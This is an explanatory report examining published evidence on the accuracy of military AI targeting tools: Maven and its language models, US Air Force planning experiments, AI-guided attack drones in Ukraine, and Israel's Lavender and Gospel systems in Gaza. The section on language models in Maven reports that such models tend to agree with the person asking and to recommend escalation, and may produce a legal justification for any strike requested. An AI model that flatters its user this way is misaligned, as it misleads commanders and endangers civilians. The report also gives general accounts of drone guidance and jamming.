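These tests also leave out the red cross and the other emblems that mark medical staff, vehicles and buildings as protected under the Geneva Conventions. The published results cover people, vehicles, buildings and other objects, but don't include how often the software recognises an emblem. This is a serious gap, because if the only available class is "vehicle", a detector can get a perfect score on vehicles without distinguishing ambulances from trucks.

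Emblems are also hard to see from above. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a cross one metre wide is about three pixels across. A heat-sensing camera may not show the cross, because the paint is usually about as warm as the metal around it. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven's map outlines hospitals, schools and other no-strike zones in blue. This works only for places that somebody has already recorded, so the map may not show an ambulance's current position or a newly opened field hospital.

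A useful test would include marked ambulances and clinics, in snow and dust as well as clear weather, and report the share that the software identified as military targets. It would also need to include medical vehicles with no visible emblem, which are still protected. Software that learned to treat a missing emblem as a sign of a military vehicle could put them at greater risk. The Pentagon may have run such tests in secret, but the published figures give no reason to assume so.

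### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most quoted result for the Maven Smart System as a whole concerns staffing. Probasco studied the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps showed it could match the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many regard as the most efficient in American military history. The 2003 cell had the support of more than 2,000 staff, while the corps had about 20 people in its targeting cell.

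This hundredfold difference measures staffing and efficiency. Probasco doesn't report how many targets either cell misidentified. Her team studied how the Pentagon managed to build the software and deliberately left out details of its performance. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project as commander of the corps, also judged progress by how efficient targeting became.

The comparison is also between a war and an exercise. In Iraq, the staff faced an enemy who was hiding and civilians whose presence nobody had planned. Accuracy should be easier to measure in an exercise, because the organisers know where the practice targets are and could count every target the cell missed and every decoy it chose, but no such count is public. The figure of 20 also covers only the people in the cell, and presumably leaves out the company engineers who maintained the algorithms and were sometimes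 essential. Soldiers told Probasco's team that they once noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it.

A smaller staff has fewer people to notice a mistake. If 20 people split the thousand decisions an hour that army leaders hope for, and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

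The US Air Force has published error rates for plans, but not for identifying targets. In 2025 it ran three experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each, software companies and a military coding team built tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the Air Force compared the results with what the battle managers did unaided.

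The first experiment, in April, dealt with deciding whether it was possible and permissible to attack, rescue or resupply something on the battlefield. Battle managers worked through one scenario with only their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an Air Force account, reports that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said machine errors were "on par with human error". Because everyone did the unaided scenario first, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

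In the second experiment, in July and August, the task was to choose the best available weapon to destroy a target that someone had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) again reported that the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, a rate at which 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 invalid ones. The department said that a single adjustment would have raised the valid share to more than 90 percent, but nobody had yet tested the adjusted software.

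Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, gave a more guarded account than the press release did. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the software's plans would work. The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. An officer would have to know the weapon and the forecast to catch that. If checking each plan took two minutes, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the human staff needed to write their three.

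In the third experiment, in September, staff from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship or moving aircraft whose base had been damaged. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of its plans met the same standard.

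Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave most of the reasons for caution about its results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software got the same 20 or so pages of instructions and weapons data, but only the people forgot them under pressure. The company with the 97 percent score also reworked every spreadsheet and document into a form its program could use. So the human score of 48 percent is a poor guide to how well experienced planners do their normal work, and the 97 percent might be hard to repeat with messy data during a war.

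The 97 percent is also the best score among several tools, while the 48 percent covers the human plans in general. The Air Force didn't publish the scores of the other tools or of the best human team, and it didn't name the companies. It organised the experiment, judged the plans and announced the results. It didn't explain in its accounts whether the judges knew which plans came from software, which matters because whether a plan is "viable" is partly a matter of opinion.

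The tool in Claude's example had failed to allow for cloud. The simulation in the third experiment couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the developers had fixed that problem. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing such plans is one of 13 steps towards an order that a force can carry out.

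The experiments are still good evidence that software can draft plans very quickly, and fair evidence that the best software makes no more planning errors than people who are tired, hurried and working outside their speciality. But they provide no evidence about how well software identifies targets. A plan to bomb a warehouse can count as valid if it picks the right aircraft, fuel load and bomb, even if the warehouse holds only civilian goods.

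### Language models inside Maven

The language models in the Maven Smart System reportedly answer users' questions about the data. According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude also ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Manson told Bateman that the models speed up the steps around finding targets in images, but do not find the targets themselves.

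The international law scholars Woodcock and Dorsey write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that the Pentagon has also connected xAI's Grok to Maven. They cite reports that Grok generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 96 hours of the Iran war. "Generated" could mean that Grok pulled known sites from a database and put them in order, in which case the database's mistakes would carry over to the list. It could also mean that Grok worked out new targets from scattered reports and could have added mistakes of its own.

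A language model writes by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. It can work from documents that the user supplies, but it can also produce a fluent sentence that none of them supports, an error known as a hallucination. For example, if a report says that trucks visited a warehouse at night, the model's summary might say that they delivered rockets there. Omissions are harder to notice. A summary that leaves out an analyst's remark that nobody has checked the site since March will mislead the reader even if every sentence in it is true.

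Manson also warned that the models tend to agree with the person asking and that several studies have found them inclined to recommend escalation. Agreeing with the person asking is a particular problem for the legal drafts, because an officer who asks for a justification of a strike will probably get one. One test would be to give the model the same facts and ask it to argue that the strike is unlawful. If the second memo is as persuasive as the first, the commander can't learn much about the law from either. Developers can have a model check its own answer before showing it, but if the check relies on the same outdated record, it will probably miss the same mistake.

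No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for Claude or Grok in Maven. Measuring their accuracy would take a different test for each task. For summaries, reviewers could count the claims that the source documents don't support and the important facts that the summaries omit. For legal drafts, military lawyers could judge the same cases without seeing the model's answers, and testers could count how often their conclusions differed from the model's. Ranking targets is harder to test because commanders disagree about which target matters most, but testers could at least check whether rewording the request changes the order.

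The closest thing to a public result is Ohlund's statement that his team saw no hallucinations in the third Air Force experiment. That was a two-week trial of unnamed tools, and the organisers supplied the weapons data in advance. Maven's intelligence files are far larger and contain some reports that contradict each other. Ohlund added that hallucination remains a risk, particularly with language models not trained on military jargon and acronyms.

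## How AI guidance changes drone hit rates in Ukraine

The largest accuracy gain claimed for AI in combat is for small attack drones in Ukraine. Their hit rate (the share of launched weapons that strike the object aimed at) reportedly rises from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent when software steers the last stretch of the flight. This task is easier than the one Maven's detectors perform, because a pilot has usually found the target already.

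### How the drone flies the last stretch

Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies into the target while watching live video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, explains why so many miss. The pilot has to control tilt, turn and throttle by hand, and the signal can lag by two to three seconds. In that time, a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres.

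The radio link also fails often. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone can lose contact with its pilot just as it begins its final approach. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukraine sometimes jams its own drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal.

Terminal guidance is software that takes over for the last part of a drone's flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, whose software handles the last 500 metres. The pilot flew it by hand towards a car that an employee was driving across a field. He selected the car, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car.

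The manufacturer, The Fourth Law, also demonstrated its system to CSIS. One algorithm tracks the target's movement across the picture, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps refining the target's outline. The software runs on a small computer that comes with the drone's camera in a module costing around $50 to $100. So if a pilot locks on from 500 metres away and loses the link at 300, the drone will keep flying toward the target.

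The software also does the hardest part of the flying, so the pilot's skill matters less. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day.

Lock-on can't help a pilot who loses the link to the drone before seeing the target. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2025) cites a Ukrainian drone manufacturer who complained that Russian jammers stood along the front line instead of near the targets, which made it hard to keep contact after launch. The widely used VGI-9 guidance system partly solves this with a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. Locks can also fail. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

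### Where the figures come from

The CSIS figures come from dozens of interviews Bondar drew on, with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. She writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed the hit rates were correct, but she doesn't describe a trial or give a number of flights. The manufacturers were selling this software and the armed forces had begun to buy it, so both had reasons to think well of it, though they also knew the drones best. Their agreement is weak evidence if they were all repeating a number they had heard.

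In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that AI-operated FPV drones could achieve hit rates of around 80 percent. Reuters' *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, from later that year, presents this figure as a prediction. In March 2025, CSIS reported nearly the same figure as a rate already achieved.

CSIS adds that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is close to restating the hit rates, so it adds little separate evidence. If each launch has the same chance of success, the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate, which is about eight drones at 12 percent and between one and two at 75 percent. The study also says that guidance makes strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed", but this fits only part of the range it reports. An increase from 20 to 70 percent multiplies the hit rate by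 three and a half, while an increase from 10 to 80 percent multiplies it by eight.

### Which pilots, drones and targets

The size of the gain depends heavily on who was flying before.

| Source | Pilots or missions | Hit rate without AI | Hit rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Headline comparison | 10–20% | 70–80% |
| CSIS | Most cheap FPV missions | 10–15% | not given |
| CSIS | Highly skilled operators | 30–50% | not given |
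| Reuters | Most FPV units | 30–50% | about 80% (predicted) |
| Reuters | New pilots | as low as 10% | about 80% (predicted) |

A novice whose hit rate rose from 10 to 80 percent would hit eight times as often. For a pilot who already hits 30 to 50 percent of the time, a rate of 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times as high. The official gave 30–50 percent as the rate for most units, whereas CSIS gives it for highly skilled operators. The two sources may differ because jamming became worse between the reports, or because the people quoted counted differently.

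They could have counted launches differently. Suppose crews launch 100 drones and lose 40 before the pilots can see a target. The pilots lock on with the other 60, and 45 of those hit. The hit rate is then 75 percent of the drones that locked on but 45 percent of those launched, which is no better than the official's figure for ordinary units without AI. CSIS reports a "target engagement success rate" without defining whether it starts at launch or at lock-on. The choice could matter a great deal, because jamming reportedly brings down at least half of FPV drones before they reach the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes: Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate*, a summary of a Forbes article. In the same article, developers claim an 80 percent hit rate, but the commander of a National Guard drone unit describes mixed results from its own field tests.

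Many outcomes are also unknown. Dmytro Vovchuk, an executive at the Ukrainian software company NORDA Dynamics, told Reuters that crews could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy jamming around high-value targets, where the software is most useful. His company had delivered more than 10,000 units by then, and he said three tanks had "definitely" been destroyed with its systems, which had also been used in many strikes on supply targets. If crews leave out flights whose outcome nobody saw, the resulting hit rate could be much too high or much too low.

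The choice of missions could also distort the comparison. In 2024, the deputy defence minister said the armed forces were using AI drones selectively, in special operations. Those crews may have been better than average and may have had harder targets. Some strikes also have no unaided equivalent to compare them with. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot recalls a 20-kilometre strike that his crew "simply could not" have made without the software.

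Hit rates also depend on what counts as a hit. Drone operators told CSIS that current systems work within a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily at its weakest point. A drone that breaks a tank's track and one that burns out the turret could both count as hits.

A fair trial would give the same crews guided and unguided drones in random order, send them against similar targets and count every launch. It should also include fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands. These resist jamming without any AI, so comparing guided drones only with jammed radio drones exaggerates what AI adds. No such trial seems to be public. Guidance very probably helps, because it addresses two known causes of misses. But a fivefold gain is plausible only for the weakest pilots, and the available figures suggest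 that experienced crews gain less than threefold.

### From a few thousand drones to most of the front

In June 2025, Stepanenko found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested lock-on drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres and the drones had trouble following moving targets, though guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Three months earlier, CSIS had reported much better performance, with an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat, and said the VGI-9 could strike vehicles moving at 80 kilometres an hour. Better cameras might explain some of this difference, since recognition becomes unreliable when a target covers only a few pixels.

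Both studies could still be right about hit rates, because AI guidance can work well even if few drones have it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly 2 million drones. Even if each of the 10,000 hit 75 percent of the time instead of 15 percent, the hit rate of the whole fleet would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points. Meanwhile, both armies expanded their use of fibre-optic drones, which were simpler and already worked.

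The finding of limited use is now out of date. Trench Art, a military news site, reports that large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Ukraine's defence ministry counts more than 200 companies making AI-powered drones and says it wants to equip every drone at the front with the technology, according to *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN. By October 2026, dozens of military units were using the Lupynis, according to NPR.

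The evidence on hit rates is out of date. *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, a 2026 article in The Decoder, still relies on the CSIS numbers from March 2025. Ukraine does publish strike totals, and DroneXL (2026) cites 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, nearly a third of them on personnel. That total can't be converted into a hit rate without the number of launches, and it doesn't separate AI-guided drones from the rest.

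### When the pilot marks the wrong object

The tracker follows whatever the pilot has marked, even if the pilot has misidentified it. Reuters described the 20-kilometre strike as hitting "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. The strike would count as a hit even if the target was a decoy or a farmer's tractor.

Better guidance can raise the number of civilians hit. Suppose crews launch 1,000 drones and mistakenly aim 40 of them at civilian vehicles. With a hit rate of 15 percent, six of those 40 hit. With a hit rate of 75 percent, 30 do. Civilian vehicles make up 4 percent of the hits in both cases, but the higher rate endangers five times as many people. If crews keep launching until they hit, all 40 vehicles are struck with either kind of drone, and better guidance only reduces the number of drones used. Better guidance should also reduce the number of drones that lose their signal and crash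 in unintended places, which is a benefit in a town.

Light vehicles are an obvious source of such mistakes. In DroneXL's breakdown of the 2025 strikes, 62,000 were on light vehicles, more than twice the number on heavy armour. One Ukrainian guidance kit, ZIR, can recognise "civilian automobiles" and minivans among its target types. Soldiers use ordinary cars and vans as well as army trucks, so a pilot can't tell from a correct label of "minivan" whether the vehicle is carrying ammunition or a family.

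Once jamming cuts the link, the pilot can't correct the mistake either. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a child runs up to the car in that time, a pilot with a working link may still be able to steer away. Without the link, the drone's lock-on lets it continue the attack, and the pilot can't call it off.

### Drones that search for their own targets

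Since spring 2026, Ukraine has also used guided drones far behind the front. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* describes strikes on Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres from the front line, some on roads that civilians also use. One of the weapons is the American-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. Nick Brown of the defence intelligence company Janes, quoted by Teslova (2026), said Ukraine could launch hundreds of these drones towards a general area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they found them.

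Accounts differ on how much a person still decides. RFE/RL reports a "choose-and-forget" attack in which an operator picks an object, possibly one the software has flagged, and the drone completes the attack. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, said a human always authorises the strike. Some experts think the Hornet drone can find and strike targets by itself.

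In either case, the software now helps find the target, so its detection rate and false alarm rate matter as well as its hit rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, and the software flags 80 percent of the military vehicles and 2 percent of the civilian ones. It will flag 40 military and 19 civilian vehicles. An operator may recognize some of the 19 as civilian, but a drone acting alone would attack them all. No measured false alarm rate for the Hornet seems to be public.

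The available evidence on detection is not encouraging. An anonymous officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots spotted, despite training on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes glinting puddles for vehicles, so operators have to check automatic locks. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company that works with Ukraine, claimed that its model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. He demonstrated this with percentages displayed above vehicles on a screen, which are apparently the model's own confidence scores, not test results.

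Russian crews have begun painting zebra stripes on their trucks to exploit this weakness. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that a person could easily see through the disguise but that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of images, after which the Russians could change the pattern. Developers could instead define any large truck as a target, but the software would then flag more civilian trucks. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy gave the example of a program that learns to recognise military buses and must not mistake school buses for them.

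Russia has similar weapons. Stepanenko describes a Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike, with 30 to 50 launches a day in the spring of 2025. In June 2026, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on drone warfare, said that AI which chooses its own targets was still in early combat testing on both sides, according to the Croatian tportal report *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*. In a September interview reported by Gwara Media (2026), he said that Russia was ahead and had used AI-driven drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May.

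In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone had chosen its final target itself, according to a New York Times report cited in TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. The drone carried an Nvidia computer module and had no radio antenna. The investigators also found readable object-recognition software in the wreckage, according to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026).

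The investigators work for one side in the war, but the physical evidence is fairly strong. The drone had no antenna, so no operator could have steered it at the end of its flight. Somebody could have loaded the petrol station's coordinates before launch, but the recognition software makes it more likely that the drone was searching for a target. If so, the drone hit its intended target if the software was set to find petrol stations, but if it was set to find military trucks, the software made a detection error and the drone then flew accurately to the wrong place.

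## How Israel's systems selected people and buildings in Gaza

The detectors in Ukraine's drones recognise objects by their appearance. Membership of an armed group is not visible, so software that rates people has to infer it from data such as phone calls, contacts and movements. These ratings are also harder to check, because an analyst can zoom in on a tractor mislabelled as a tank but may have only the intercepts and location data that produced a person's rating.

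"Hamas member" is also a vaguer category than "tank". One Israeli intelligence source asked whether a man counts as an operative if he helps Hamas in various ways but takes no salary from it, or if he has left the group. Developers answer such questions, perhaps without noticing, when they choose whose data to train the program on.

The source was speaking to reporters for *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It relies mainly on six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war in Gaza. The Israeli military denies much of their account, including the claim that software chose whom to attack.

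### From a rating to a bombed house

According to the officers, Lavender's developers gave it data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program identified characteristics these people shared and searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a rating in such a program, though it doesn't name Lavender. The examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though many civilians also change phones and move house during a war.

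In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and only after officers had established each man's role, address and whereabouts. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it extended home bombings to every member of the military wings. Officers didn't know who most of the junior members were, because nobody had routinely tracked them. Lavender supplied names, and at its peak it flagged 37,000 people, or about 1.6 percent of the population. This figure is not a death toll, and the military denied that any such kill list existed.

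The officers said they didn't have to find out why Lavender had flagged someone. One senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the voice on the phone was a man's, since the military wings had no women. This check could reveal that a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his son or brother. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a fighter had passed his phone to another man.

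Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", then tracked the flagged people and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's house. The officers said the army bombed homes as a first option because people were easiest to find there. One recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. To save expensive bombs, three sources said, the army used only unguided ones against junior targets, often destroying the whole house. According to UN figures for the first month of the war, more than half of the people killed, 6,120, came from 1,340 families.

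Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. In a later part of the investigation, reprinted by Transcend, a source describes a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he and his family had moved elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. The strike missed him, though Lavender may have been right about him and the bomb may have landed where the pilot aimed it.

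One officer said the army bombed junior militants en masse only in the first week or two of the war, but others said it began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks in. So it isn't clear how many of the early strikes on homes were based on Lavender's ratings alone.

### The sample behind the 90 percent figure

Before approving automatic use of Lavender's lists, the army reportedly had intelligence staff check a random sample of several hundred people the program had selected. They judged it right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. Because the sample came from people already on the list, the 90 percent figure is a positive predictive value, and the 10 percent "error rate" in press reports is the share of the list flagged by mistake.

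If the 90 percent accuracy rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. Sampling error would change this only a little. With a sample of 300, for example, the true rate would probably be between about 86 and 93 percent.

The definition of affiliation matters more, because Hamas also governed Gaza and the people affiliated with it included police officers and ministry staff. The military's own legal test for targeting a person is membership of an organised armed group or direct participation in hostilities. +972 Magazine describes the 90 percent in one place as affiliation with Hamas and in another as membership of its military wing, a difference that could amount to thousands of people. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers.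 If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a flagged rescue worker as a correct result.

They may also have relied on the same intelligence as the program. If so, both could have misidentified a man as a fighter because he had bought a used phone from one.

Staff also sampled the list at only one threshold, so the 90 percent they found can't be assumed to hold for people added later. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower ratings because commanders were demanding more. When the army defined an operative more broadly, the program flagged civil defence staff and police officers. The real share of operatives at each threshold is unknown, but suppose the list had 20,000 people when staff took the sample, and 90 percent were operatives. If a lower threshold then added 17,000 people, of whom 60 percent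 were operatives, the share for the whole list would fall to about 76 percent.

B. nevertheless defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical procedure more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is reasonable, since grief and anger can distort judgment. To test it, the army would have had to compare Lavender's list with one that officers compiled by hand in the same weeks, and no such comparison seems to be public.

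### Gospel and the supply of buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that Gospel automatically cross-references sources such as phone conversations, satellite images and mobile signals. Before the war, the army had a "target bank" of hundreds of people and places that staff had researched and vetted. Eleven officers and officials said the air force used up much of this bank within days. Many intelligence officers then came under pressure to propose a certain number of new targets each day.

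Gospel could quickly supply hundreds of targets, according to the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), which NZ Herald also carried. According to a summary in The Jerusalem Post, algorithms produce the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other military targets, an intelligence analyst vets them, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank. Image-recognition software can find tiny changes across years of satellite images, such as disturbed farmland where someone may have buried a launcher. A former military leader who had worked on the systems said this reduced a week's work to 30 minutes.

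Disturbed soil is visible, although laying a new water pipe also disturbs it. Conversations are harder to interpret, and the software had trouble with slang. One person, speaking to the Washington Post, questioned whether he really wanted "to hear about every watermelon in Gaza".

With buildings, the difficult question is often what the software should count as a target. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, the November 2023 investigation that brought Gospel to wide attention, reported that the army had expanded its authorisation to bomb non-military targets. BDS Movement's *Everything is intentional*, a campaign group's digest of that investigation, quotes a source who said that Hamas had something in every building in Gaza, so anyone who wanted to could justify bombing a high-rise. If that is the standard, Gospel could correctly find a Hamas office on the third floor of a tower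 where forty families live, but that wouldn't settle whether the tower was a lawful target or whether a strike was proportionate.

There seems to be no public sample check of Gospel like the one done on Lavender. According to an article archived by the AI Incident Database, one officer said the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality", and the military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also concludes that these tools were used more for speed than accuracy. It adds that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the systems.

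### Estimating who was inside

Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) quotes an Israeli source in the November 2023 investigation who claimed that the army knew "exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home". Later reporting contradicts this. In earlier wars, staff had spent a long time verifying how many people were in a house. According to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to Kingsley, officers in this war routinely used a simple model to estimate that number when they lacked better data.

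The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, which works out at an average of about 3,700 residents each. It compared current phone and Wi-Fi use in each sector with prewar use to estimate what share of the residents had stayed. Officers then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

estimated occupants = prewar occupants × estimated share of the sector's residents who stayed

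If half of a sector's residents appeared to have left, a house for ten would count as holding five people.

The model can estimate a neighbourhood's total population correctly but be wrong about every house in it. Suppose ten houses have ten residents each, half of the people leave, and the remaining 50 shelter in two of the houses. The model would estimate five people in each house, when eight are empty and two hold 25 people each. People do gather like this in wartime, and one source told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

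Dead phones lower the estimate further. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) points out that Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and blocked fuel imports, the only power station had stopped working, and the telephone network was heavily damaged. If half of the residents stay but a third of them can't charge their phones, the model estimates 3.3 people in a house that holds five. Phone signals can also place a person in the wrong neighbourhood. Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* notes that young children and some elderly people may have no phone at all, and that it is unknown whether the model allows for them. The population figures may also have been out of date. Data that the military apparently posted online by mistake matched a census from ten years earlier, when more than a quarter of Gaza's current residents had not been born.

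Even a correct count could go out of date before the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had already left, and the bomb killed two women, an official familiar with the attack told Kingsley.

Statistical estimates can be more accurate than traditional intelligence. Just Security gives the example of Allied mathematicians in the Second World War, who used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. Intelligence reports had said 1,400, and German records later showed 245. But the mathematicians were estimating a national total, and an officer in Gaza needed to know who was in one house. Just Security expects the military to argue that a rough estimate was better than none in the first days of the war,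 but responds that officers could usually have checked the house because surveillance drones covered all of Gaza around the clock.

In the most careful assessments, the military hacked a target's phone to hear who was with him, or traced the phones of the building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour. It often lacked the time to do this for junior militants. The Washington Post's account also differs from the phone-only model, because it describes software that used drone footage to help estimate civilian harm. The methods may have varied between units or changed during the war.

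Senior American special operations officers warned the Israelis repeatedly from November 2023 that the model was giving dangerously imprecise results, two US military officials told Kingsley. The simplest way to test the estimates was to compare them with the number of people killed. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence did this partly by listening to relatives' phone calls after a strike. Sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that the army had dropped the procedure for junior targets to save time, and that they often didn't know whether the target had died, so the army also couldn't use the results of those strikes to check Lavender.

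### How many deaths officers could approve

The best evidence on how many civilian deaths the military permitted comes from orders that the New York Times reviewed and verified with officers familiar with them. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the high command authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was one of the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be harmed. Sometimes officers could risk five civilian deaths, and only rarely ten or more. On 8 October another order allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and two days later the military removed that limit.

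This fits the account in +972 Magazine, whose sources gave limits of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. For a few senior commanders, the military approved strikes that it expected to endanger more than 100 civilians. By comparison, an American general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. He said the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

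Very deadly strikes became common, although a limit of 20 doesn't mean that 20 people died in each one. Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 alone that each killed at least 15 people, nearly five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere. In its *Patterns of harm analysis* of the same month, more than nine in ten of the women and children killed died in residential buildings.

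The military attacked Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior Islamic Jihad commander, under both the old and the new rules. In 2014 it phoned his neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the house, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning, and a guided one-ton bomb killed him, 20 members of his extended family and at least one neighbour. Kingsley reports no mistake about his identity, and the bomb seems to have landed where intended.

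### The military's reply and the length of the reviews

The military gave its fullest answer in a statement published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own stricter rules.

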